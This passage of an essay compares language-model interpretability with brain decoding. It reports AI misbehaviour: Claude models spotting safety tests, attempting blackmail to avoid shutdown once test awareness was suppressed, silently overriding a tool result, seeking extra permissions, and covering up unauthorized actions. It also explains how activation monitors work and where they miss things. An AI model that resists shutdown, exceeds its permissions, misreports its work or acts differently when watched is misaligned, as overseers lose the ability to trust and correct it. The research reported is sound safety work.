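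The main test swaps one word for another in the model's activations. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens although it is in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the spider component of the activations with the one for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

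Swaps can also separate information that is present from information that the model uses. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task was, so the readings alone would not have shown which tasks relied on it. When the task was to name a famous author in the passage's language, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap.

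Another experiment suggests that much of what a probe detects is idle in this sense. The researchers built probes for the unstated middle step in 90 two-step questions and split each probe into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. The lens part made up roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as predicted 61 per cent of the time. Swapping the remainder produced the predicted change 28 per cent of the time, and 6 per cent when the researchers held the lens part fixed.

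The lens's words account for at most a tenth of the variation in activations, and some of its readings make no sense to anyone. It can only list single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". Gurnee and colleagues have a version for longer words, but someone must choose its vocabulary in advance.

They liken the contents of the lens to the "global workspace" from a neuroscience theory, in which information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe a back-and-forth in which the Anthropic report changed partly in response to their questions. The basic method does not depend on the workspace comparison. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

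About three months later, Ayonrinde and Lindsey introduced an improved version, the J++ lens. They had noticed that some positions in the text give very noisy sensitivities, which distort the average. The J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each, and learns how to weight them, which mostly means discarding the bad clusters. It also filters out words that appear for no good reason. They describe the work as preliminary, but in all their evaluations it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

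### How this compares with decoding brains

| Method | Needs labelled examples? | Can reveal something nobody listed? | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-scan classifier | Yes | No | What the person saw or reports recalling |
| Horikawa's captions from brain scans | Yes, captions | Partly, if a caption could describe it | The video the person was recalling |
| Probe | Yes | No | New labelled examples |
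| Attribution graph | No, but people label the features afterwards | Yes, if the substitute has a feature for it | Suppressing or swapping features |
| Activation oracle | Yes, questions with known answers | Only if someone asks | More questions with known answers |
| Natural language autoencoder | Only summaries to start with | Yes | The input, and editing the description |
| Jacobian lens | No | Yes, if a single token names it | Swapping words |

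The newer tools have largely removed the need to list possible contents in advance, a need that still limits nearly all brain decoding. Horikawa came closest to removing it for brains, and he too relied on language models to produce the text.

Decoded results are also much easier to check in models than in brains. Researchers have the complete input, can repeat a run as often as they like, and can change one component without changing the rest. But they have no independent record of how a model represents its situation, just as no camera shows which route a sleeping rat's brain is replaying. A volunteer in a scanner can usually be trusted to say which clip they were recalling, but a model's own account is less useful when the test is meant to find out whether the model is being honest.

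### Investigating incidents

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user mentioned drinking vodka at three in the morning and got a reply in Russian. The word "vodka" does not seem to have caused the switch. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They found similar early references in four other transcripts, each with a different language.

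Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. Training on such examples could have led the model to guess a user's "real" language from slight hints. The researchers found such examples in the training data. This is the most convincing of the documented uses because the autoencoder's descriptions led to a specific guess that the researchers could confirm without the autoencoder.

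Opus 4.6 also sometimes ignored the results its tools returned. Researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only when the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore think it noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

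In a similar case, the Jacobian lens showed "hiding" before the tool had returned its result. The model's instructions had described tool calls as private, which could explain the word, so a single suggestive word like this is poor evidence of intent.

The tools can also give different results. Gurnee and colleagues gave an AI investigator either the lens or the autoencoder and asked it to assess 18 claims about six transcripts. The investigator did about equally well with either tool on four transcripts, but with the lens it found nothing specifically Russian before "vodka". The test treated the autoencoder's findings as correct, so it cannot show which tool was right.

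### Detecting awareness of a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well because it has recognised the test. Developers can search its written reasoning for mentions of a test, but a model may recognise one without mentioning it. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. It did not do so and never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

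Since nobody can observe directly whether a model suspects a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure moved when it should. They described the activations at 50 randomly chosen tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any description referred to a test. An automated grader judged the descriptions, and agreed with two of the researchers on 97 per cent of a sample of 186. They made three comparisons:

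- Tests against real use. The measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and both turned out to be about designing tests. It flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 test suites. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested.
- Steering. Pushing the activations towards or away from a pattern associated with testing raised or lowered the measure in all six suites they tried.
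- Realism. Rewriting test prompts to resemble ordinary requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all 11 suites, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

Dubach gives figures of 26 per cent for SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, and under 1 per cent for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

These percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they do not give the probability that the model suspects it is being tested. If each description had a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, sampling 50 tokens would wrongly flag about 5 per cent of transcripts, and sampling 500 would wrongly flag about 39 per cent. The method can also miss cases. In the blackmail tests, it flagged fewer transcripts than a simple search of the model's written reasoning, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens seldom fell near the relevant remark.

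Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether this awareness affects behaviour. In Sonnet 4.5, they removed the components for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" during six versions of the blackmail scenario. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. Attempted blackmail rose from none of 180 runs to 13. The model still refused in most runs, usually on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour. The removed components may also have other functions, such as helping the model judge whether an email is genuine. Even so, a company that looked only at the original 180 runs would have missed the risk of blackmail.

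### Monitors in production

Anthropic says it increasingly applies interpretability to real models, in part to detect unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning. Lindsey's December 2026 update on the team's priorities says that tools for turning activations into text now underlie monitors running in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Error rates for such monitors are hard to find, but one research result gives a rough idea of the difficulty. Gurnee and colleagues built a simple detector of test awareness from two words in the lens, "fictional" and "simulation". They compared its scores with the autoencoder's flags, which marked 198 of about 94,000 positions in Opus 4.6 transcripts. Given one flagged and one unflagged position, the detector scored the flagged one higher about 85 per cent of the time.

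Flagged positions are rare, so most of the detector's alarms would be false. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that catches three-quarters of the flagged positions also catches about a fifth of the unflagged ones, which would mean roughly 150 hits and nearly 20,000 false alarms. The detector was only a proof of concept, and a better one would raise fewer false alarms, but any monitor for rare behaviour needs a very low false-alarm rate.

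An autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every activation becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Probes and the Jacobian lens need only a little extra arithmetic. A company could use them to screen everything and run the autoencoder only on the parts they flag as suspicious, but it would then miss anything the probes and the lens fail to flag.

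The Jacobian lens misses some information that a model is using. When Gurnee and colleagues had a model continue text with lines of a fixed width, the model broke lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When they asked it how long a line was, numbers appeared and it answered correctly. They warn that misbehaviour that training has made automatic might also leave no trace in the lens. Autoencoders may miss information in a similar way, because a model with a planted trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other methods can detect it in the activations.

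## Surveys and forecasts of when brains and models would be understood

Neuroscientists and AI researchers have both given dates for understanding the networks they study. Most of those dates are years away, but one has passed and another is weeks away, so the forecasting record can already be checked in part.

### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists between August and October 2024 and found them divided over whether anyone could read memories from a preserved brain. They emailed one group who had published on engrams or on using electron microscopes to study learning, and another who had presented work at Cosyne, the computational neuroscience conference, between 2022 and 2024. Of the 312 people who responded, 33 were from the first group and 279 from the second.

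The researchers first asked what memories are made of. In 2016, Mu-ming Poo and colleagues had claimed a clear consensus that engrams lie in specific assemblies of synapses. Of those surveyed, 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in which neurons connect and how strongly, rather than molecular details inside cells.

They agreed much less about how finely someone would have to measure a brain to get a memory out of it, which the researchers call the critical scale. Most thought that atomic detail would be unnecessary, and most thought that at least some individual molecules would matter. No particular scale stood out between individual molecules and structures about 500 nanometres across. This is compatible with placing memory in the synapses, because the strength of a synapse depends partly on its receptor molecules. But nobody can name a basic unit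 of memory. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues contrast this with genetics, where everyone knows that three letters of DNA specify one building block of a protein.

The researchers then asked how likely it was that a chemically fixed brain, stored in the cold with its structure almost perfectly intact, would hold enough information, in theory, to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer was 41 per cent, but the answers clustered near 10 per cent and 75 per cent, so the median describes neither cluster. The engram specialists gave a lower median than the Cosyne group, 30 per cent against 50, but there were so few specialists that the difference could be due to chance.

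When asked what someone trying to read memories might need besides a snapshot of the brain's structure, 46.5 per cent of respondents chose recordings of the brain's changing activity and 43 per cent chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states. Experimenters have relied on the second kind of information in every engram experiment so far.

The survey's dates concern whole-brain emulation, a digital copy of a brain that responds just as the original would. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that one would exist for each of three species. The median answers were:

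| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The worm's wiring diagram came out in 1986, and the typical respondent expects a working copy in 2045, 59 years later. The dates for humans are less precise than they look, because respondents had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125, then to 2150 and 2200.

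These forecasts are also hard to reconcile with another answer. The researchers asked whether anyone could, in theory, build an emulation that reproduced an animal's long-term memories, given a complete map of its brain and recordings from the same animal. The median probability was 62 per cent, or 40 per cent without the recordings. Yet the typical respondent was 90 per cent confident that a human emulation would exist by 2200, and nobody should be more confident that something will exist than that it is possible. The two medians may reflect different people, or respondents may not have thought carefully about the year 2200.

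A brain emulation would give neuroscientists roughly what AI researchers have now, a network that they can run, copy and alter at will but still have to interpret.

### What a low response rate can support

About 4,100 people received the survey invitation and were offered $75 or $20 to finish. Excluding email addresses that no longer worked, only 12.1 per cent of the engram specialists and 7.3 per cent of the Cosyne group responded. The true level of agreement that memory lies mainly in connections and synapses could therefore be anywhere from about 5 per cent, if everyone who didn't respond disagreed, to about 98 per cent, if they all agreed.

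Neither extreme is believable, but the number of responses doesn't rule them out. It limits only the random error, which is about 6 percentage points either way for a result like the 70.5 per cent. The bigger worry is that people with certain opinions were more likely to respond. It is somewhat reassuring that the invitation mentioned the neuroscience of memory but not brain preservation or emulation, so enthusiasts for those subjects had no special reason to take part. Also, about three-quarters of those who started the survey finished it, and their age, education and number of publications were similar to those of the people who gave up. However, one of the three researchers belongs to the European Biostasis Foundation, which promotes research into preserving people after death, and this is relevant when interpreting a hopeful number about preserved brains.

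The survey is much better evidence of disagreement than of any particular probability or date. Differences in who responded could easily move a median from 30 to 41 per cent, but it's hard to see how they would produce two separate camps in a field that agreed. Respondents also seemed unaware of the split. They tended to guess that their colleagues would give probabilities of decoding memories similar to their own (the correlation was 0.76), which suggests they probably hadn't debated the question thoroughly with each other.

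Even with a perfect response rate, the survey would only measure opinions about brains. The respondents know the same published experiments as everyone else, which don't settle whether a preserved brain is readable. Their dates also depend on funding, instruments that don't exist yet and how much AI speeds up the work, and memory researchers are not especially well placed to predict these.

### What AI researchers expected of 2028

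Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a much larger survey, which they ran in October 2023. It covered 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. One question was whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choice. "True reasons" meant that the AI correctly explained its internal decision-making in a way people could understand, whether or not the decision was a good one. According to the study's 2024 preprint, 912 people answered:

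| Chance that users will know the true reasons in 2028 | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 26% |
| 10–40% | 35% |
| About even | 20% |
| 60–90% | 15% |
| Above 90% | 5% |

If everyone meant the middle of the bracket they chose, the average probability is about 36 per cent.

This would require the AI itself to give the explanation to ordinary users, which is different from most of what interpretability researchers are working towards. A developer could have excellent tools for reading activations while its customers still had to rely on the model's own account. The respondents also considered whether at least some leading systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. That should be easier, with fifteen more years and only "some" systems required, but the median answer was only one bracket higher, at about even odds.

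Developments since 2023 mostly favour the pessimists. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models leave more of their reasoning unwritten, users will learn less from what the models write. Two years remain, but the 61 per cent who put the chance at 40 per cent or lower look likely to be right.

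Their forecasts on other questions are a reason to be cautious about the exact numbers. Half the respondents named the year by which a development would have a given chance of happening, and the other half estimated its chance of happening by a given year. For machines that outperform people at every task, the 50 per cent point was 17 years away in the first version and 34 years away in the second. Averaging over both versions gave 2047. A similar question about automating every occupation gave 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The 2047 estimate had been 2060 a year earlier. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

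In a July 2025 reply to AlexChalk's forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Katja Grace wrote that the results of a newer round, a 2024 survey, should be out soon. The journal article that followed in October 2025 covers only the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

### A human brain by 2019

The best-known forecast in neuroscience has failed. In July 2009 Henry Markram, who was simulating pieces of rat brain at a Swiss university, told a conference in Oxford that a human brain could be built and that "we can do it in 10 years". In 2013 the European Union chose his proposal, the Human Brain Project, as one of its two flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about a billion euros over a decade.

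Many neuroscientists thought the plan was premature. In 2014 hundreds of them criticised the project's narrow aims and its management in an open letter and threatened a boycott. A mediator largely agreed with the critics. The project replaced its leadership in 2015 and concentrated on brain atlases and shared computing tools. When it ended in September 2023, it had spent roughly 600 million euros and had not produced a simulated human brain.

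In 2015, Markram's group published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. A human brain has nearly three million times as many. Comparing neuron counts understates the gap, because a simulation can have the right number of neurons even if most of its wiring is invented. The neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave a human brain emulation a 50% chance by a date 106 years later than Markram's.

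Markram made this forecast while raising money for the project it described, and the colleagues who objected were right, so it would be unfair to blame the whole field. The episode is a good reason to discount dates given by the leader of a large programme, but a weaker reason to discount the more cautious dates in the survey. Other researchers use the atlases, so the money was not all wasted.

### Anthropic's goal for 2027

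The most prominent date in interpretability also comes from the head of an organisation doing the work. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reach "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Amodei's forecast was more cautious than this goal. In the same essay, he said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He called this an "MRI for AI", a check-up with a high chance of finding many kinds of problems in a model, such as a tendency to deceive, a drive for power, or weaknesses that let users bypass its safeguards. He worried that it would come too late, because he thought extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

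The goal did not require anything close to full understanding, just as a doctor can spot a tumour on a scan without knowing what most of the patient's cells are doing. Amodei wrote that his researchers had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, and that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. By those figures, they had found about 3 per cent at most.

"By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. If it means before the year begins, Anthropic had about four weeks left when Lindsey published his update on 3 December 2026. He judged that the company's activation-reading monitors were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which is hard to reconcile with "reliably detect".

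"Most" is harder to judge, because nobody has a complete list of a deployed model's problems. Researchers have one only when they plant the problems themselves. In AuditBench, agents using tools that read or change activations failed more than half the time, even on the easiest group of models. These agents ran on a small model, so the result probably understates what Anthropic could manage today. But planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones.

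On the published evidence, Anthropic has not reached its goal and will miss it on the strict reading, though it has a year left on the looser one. Its shortfall is milder than Markram's, because Anthropic had some working tools within twenty months, whereas Markram's project changed its purpose when the European programme had run for less than half of his ten years.

### Two teams change their aims

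Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a change of direction on 1 December 2025. Smith, Nanda and their colleagues opened the announcement with a case from Anthropic, in which the rate of misbehaviour on its usual safety tests unexpectedly fell to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at detecting that it was being tested, and behaved well when it did.

Anthropic's researchers partly got around this with very simple arithmetic. They took the model's activations *t* on a prompt suggesting a test and its activations *r* on a matching prompt suggesting a real user. During the safety tests they then subtracted the difference from the model's activations *h*:

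new *h* = *h* − α(*t* − *r*)

where α sets the strength. Misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, said in much ruder words that the field's work towards near-complete understanding had been useless here. What worked was subtracting the difference between two prompts.

The team's own experience with sparse autoencoders supported the same conclusion. They spent most of 2024 on the method and, for the first half of the year, judged it by how accurately it reconstructed a model's activations. The score improved, but they couldn't tell how much the improvement mattered. They learned more once they tried using the autoencoders for practical tasks. For instance, they had predicted that a detector built from interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data, which was mostly false. Autoencoders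 were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but when researchers already knew what they were looking for, probes and simple steering usually worked better.

Smith and his colleagues also list technical reasons why full reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach:

- Features overlap in superposition, including across layers.
- The reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders shows no sign of going away.
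- Models repair themselves when researchers remove a component, which muddies the results of interventions.
- Models now work through long chains of reasoning, use tools and hold extended conversations, so there is much more to explain than a single prediction.
- Models designed from the start to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete with the best ordinary ones.

They now measure progress on what they call proxy tasks, problems that researchers can score today and that stand in for ones they expect later. One example is finding a hidden goal that colleagues have trained into a model. They start with the simplest method and try a complicated one only if that fails.

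Part of the reason is that the team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it takes seriously the possibility that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work, will arrive in two to five. The researchers described ambitious work as one bet among several, without calling for it to stop, and said they could not rule out that it would succeed with more time and money.

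Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey emphasizes demand for interpretability more than disappointment with it, though he too says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. As models do more reasoning that they don't write down, developers who rely on reading a model's text may miss problems that they could find in its activations. Models have also started to cause real incidents, and Lindsey mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up actions that were not allowed. Investigators of such incidents have to find out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation led it to act that way. His team still does basic research, but it no longer assumes that breaking a model into its smallest components is the right way to describe it.

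### Far from understanding, or early with tools

These decisions can be read as an admission that full understanding is a very long way off. The two teams had complete access to their own companies' models, so unlike Lashley they didn't lack measurements, and most of the obstacles on Google DeepMind's list would remain however good the measurements were. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking, and that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". The field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, so a shortage of people is not an obvious explanation.

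Some neuroscientists, like some interpretability researchers, are now reconsidering their goal as well as their methods, though neuroscientists have been working on the problem for much longer. The Transmitter's *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (2026) argues that many complex behaviours have resisted mechanistic explanation and that deciphering them may require a new concept of "understanding".

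But the decisions are a poor measure of how far off a full explanation is, because both teams were also in a hurry. A team that expects a full explanation to take fifteen years and dangerous AI to arrive in five should switch to quicker work, even if it is certain that the longer project would succeed. So we can infer from the changes that these researchers don't expect a full explanation within the next several years, but not whether they expect one in 2040 or never.

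The obstacles may also look different later. Superposition came first on Google DeepMind's list of obstacles, and ten months afterwards Cammarata argued that individual neurons are far more readable than anyone had thought. If he is even half right, DeepMind was too pessimistic about superposition. Findings on readable neurons evidently weren't enough to change Anthropic's position, since two of its researchers had published on them before Lindsey's update. Not everyone in the field agreed with the change, and a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, speaking for himself, defended the more ambitious aim.

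The decisions can also be read as showing that useful tools arrived long before full understanding, and that the teams moved to where the tools were working. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Anthropic was already using natural language autoencoders when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Anthropic now says it can understand its models' inner workings "in plain language". That claim is too strong because the autoencoders' descriptions often contain invented details, but no company could have said anything like it in 2023. The steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 restored a safety test that had stopped working.

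*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply to Google DeepMind's post, criticizes this kind of success. It argues that interpretability methods now have to compete on practical tasks against methods that need fewer resources and never look inside the model. The interpretability research that survives is therefore whatever performs best on those tasks, whether or not it explains anything. On this view, natural language autoencoders fail both because no one can trace which part of an activation produced a description and because the describing model may make things up.

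The complaint about autoencoders is overstated, since their descriptions did lead researchers to the training examples behind Claude's unexpected replies in Russian. The worry about selection is more serious. Steering against test awareness worked without anyone knowing how Sonnet 4.5 recognises a test, and a team that judged itself only by such results would have little reason to find out. Smith and his colleagues say a core difficulty of this work is checking whether misbehaviour comes from removing the model's suspicion or is a side effect of altering its activations. Knowing how the model recognises tests would help with this check.

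The reading about tools has better support than the other. The teams know from daily use which methods help them, but they don't know how far they are from a full account, only that they haven't reached one and can't see how to.

### Forecasts still open

Several of the predictions are for dates that have not yet arrived. The probabilities below were given when the surveys were conducted and the essay was written, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

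| Prediction | When made | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Users can know the true reasons for a typical AI system's choices in 2028 | 2023 | Median answer of 10–40% |
| Interpretability is a reliable "MRI for AI" by 2030–2035 | 2025 | A strong bet in favour, with no number |
| Someone has emulated a *C. elegans* by 2035 | 2024 | 10% |
| At least some leading AI systems in 2043 can be trusted to explain their actions | 2023 | Median answer of 40–60% |
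| Someone has emulated a mouse by 2065 | 2024 | 50% |

The predictions about AI will be hard to score. To decide whether a model has given its true reasons, a judge would need an independent way to learn those reasons, and interpretability researchers are still trying to develop one. Predictions about emulations are a little easier to score, because a judge could compare the copy's behaviour with the animal's. The $100,000 prize for reading a memory from a static map of synapses would make a better forecasting question than any of these, since the organisers will have to decide whether an entry has won. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked whether such a reading was possible in theory, but not when anyone would manage it.

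## How far full access and free intervention shorten the timeline

The history of neuroscience allows a rougher but more direct estimate than surveys and company goals, which record people's opinions about dates. The estimate starts with the time neuroscientists needed to reach a given level of understanding, then subtracts the time AI researchers can save because they can see and change every part of their networks.

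Olah thought interpretability researchers could skip much of the work neuroscientists have to do. His March 2021 list, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, gives six advantages and a bonus, but not every advantage carries over to language models.

### Six advantages and a bonus

Olah first notes that AI researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without noise or synaptic fatigue, and that the neurons will be unchanged if they come back later. Neuroscientists can record far less. The Simons Foundation (2021) reports that a graduate student in London used one of the newest probes of the time to record from some of her mice for more than 300 days, but such a probe records only hundreds of neurons at once.

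AI researchers also have the weights. People have worked out parts of image networks from them, but not the facts in a language model.

Image networks also contain many copies of the same neuron, because they apply each detector at every position in the picture. Olah counted only about 1,000 distinct neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, few enough for a person to look at every one. The first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million. Language models reuse their neurons for every word, but they have many more than image networks do. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million, too many to study by hand.

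Full access also lets researchers generate an image for a particular neuron. A program starts with random noise and adjusts the image until the neuron responds strongly. The features that appear are there because they raised the activation, so a researcher can tell whether the neuron detects a dog's head or only an ear. Neuroscientists have tried this using an artificial network as a stand-in for the real neuron, but then some of the image may reflect quirks of the stand-in.

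Intervention is much easier too. By 2021, researchers had removed trees and windows from generated images by switching off neurons, and had made a game-playing agent blind to one kind of enemy while leaving its other skills intact. Cammarata and others had rebuilt a large piece of a network from scratch and spliced it into a model.

Finally, everyone can study the same artificial network. A neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron can't share it with other labs, and soon loses access to it. Olah knew InceptionV1 so well that when someone at another institution posted a picture made with it, he recognised the neurons by eye. Studying artificial networks also causes no animal suffering, though he thought people should consider whether the networks might one day deserve moral concern.

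These advantages help with some of neuroscientists' obstacles much more than with others:

| Effect of full access | Obstacles |
|---|---|
| Removes | Small samples of neurons, noise, drift, differences between individuals, unknown connection strengths |
| Reduces | Interventions that push the network into unnatural states |
| Leaves | What the units are, how short a true explanation can be, how to show that nothing was missed |

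### Right answers for the wrong reason

When researchers overwrite a model's activations, they may put it in a state that no real input would produce. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), common interventions do this routinely. The unnatural state is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But the intervention may also activate a normally inactive part of the network that happens to produce the answer the researchers expected.

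In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how well anyone can tell these cases apart. They planted extra pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test sentence, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate them by pushing activations outside their normal range. Liu and Chen then intervened to try to change the models' answers, for instance so that a model would continue "The king from Paris said that" with "she" instead of "he". By switching the planted pathways off, they could see which of 1.4 million interventions had worked for the wrong reason.

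An obvious check is to measure how far the altered activations are from ordinary ones. On the pronoun task, two standard measures of distance did worse than guessing, with scores of 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Liu and Chen's own test looks further downstream. They rerun the model while holding each later neuron within the range it shows on ordinary inputs with the same answer, and see how much of the answer's lead disappears:

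score = (lead before − lead after) / typical lead

Suppose "she" leads "he" by 4 points after an intervention, but by only 1 point when the neurons are held within their normal range. Then 3 of the 4 points, or three-quarters of the lead, depended on abnormal activity. If the typical lead on ordinary text is 5 points, the score is 3/5, or 0.6.

The test worked well, scoring 0.82 to 1.00, when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. When each neuron stayed in range but their combination was abnormal, it scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version helped only in some cases.

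Interventions optimised by computer were especially prone to the problem, because the optimiser found the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, 81 to 100 per cent of the successful optimised interventions relied mainly on planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range. The problem was less common in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure reached about 30 per cent on a grammar task, but only when the researchers barred the optimiser from the directions most likely to carry the real information.

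Intervening on a model can still put it in an unnatural state, but this is a smaller obstacle than it is for brains. A flashing light that makes tagged neurons fire in step also puts a mouse's brain in an unnatural state, and nobody can hold all the downstream neurons within their normal range to test how much that matters.

Easy intervention also exposes wrong guesses quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes how Anthropic investigated reckless actions by Claude Mythos Preview, such as trying to give itself more permissions. Features for security risks were active at those moments, so suppressing them looked like a possible fix. Suppressing them made the model more reckless, apparently because the features had been helping it hold back.

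### What remains when nothing is hidden

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight, activation and error as a network learns. They write that the difficulty is "not opacity, but complexity". They expect a mathematical theory of learning, yet they list how to define a feature formally among the open problems for the next decade. Researchers already have access to all the weights and still argue about neurons, directions and circuits, so more access is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

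Full access also doesn't make a true explanation short. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the magazine AI Frontiers, note that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, or about a kilobyte, which would require a compression of a billion to one. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. A short explanation also has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

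Hendrycks and Hiscott add that interpretability has a poor record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that handled one task, and those parts did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather work from the top down, reading and steering patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists forecast weather without tracing every molecule.

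Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that neural networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves", so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. People design the training procedure but not the weights it produces, so the claim about design is only half right. Potts also concedes that he has no success story in safety to cite. When a version of GPT-4o began flattering its users to an extreme degree, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as is publicly known, nobody used its internals to find or fix the problem.

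The argument about compression seems to hold for a complete account of a model, but not for most other purposes. One sentence about mismatched translations in the training data could explain why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English speakers in Russian. The complaint about the record is also out of date, since Anthropic's researchers found that explanation by reading activations a year after the essay appeared. But they were looking for the cause of one known problem, and a developer who wants to rule out unknown problems can't choose a question with such a short answer.

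Showing that nothing was missed is hard partly because complete recordings cover only the inputs that someone tried. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention a neuron in BERT, an older language model, that responded most strongly to sentences with a clear theme in one collection of text and to a different kind of sentence in another, even though the recordings were perfect both times. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that current methods typically explain only a narrow subset of a model's capabilities, prompts or neurons.

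### How slowly neuroscientists gained access

AI researchers had complete recordings from the start, while neuroscientists only slowly became able to record more neurons at once. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* dates the earliest simultaneous recording of several neurons to 1929, in a frog's nerve. In 2011, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected 56 studies going back to the 1950s and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. At that rate, the number grew only about 46-fold between the discovery of place cells in 1971 and the first memory recall triggered by light in 2012.

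They predicted that researchers would record about 1,000 neurons at once within 15 years. *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026) finds that this has largely come true, and that recording hundreds to thousands of neurons is now routine. Growth has also sped up. xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) fitted an accelerating curve to the electrode data and got a current doubling time of 3.6 years, though Stevenson's own re-analysis gave 4.5 to 5.6. For microscopes that film glowing neurons, the doubling time was a little under two years.

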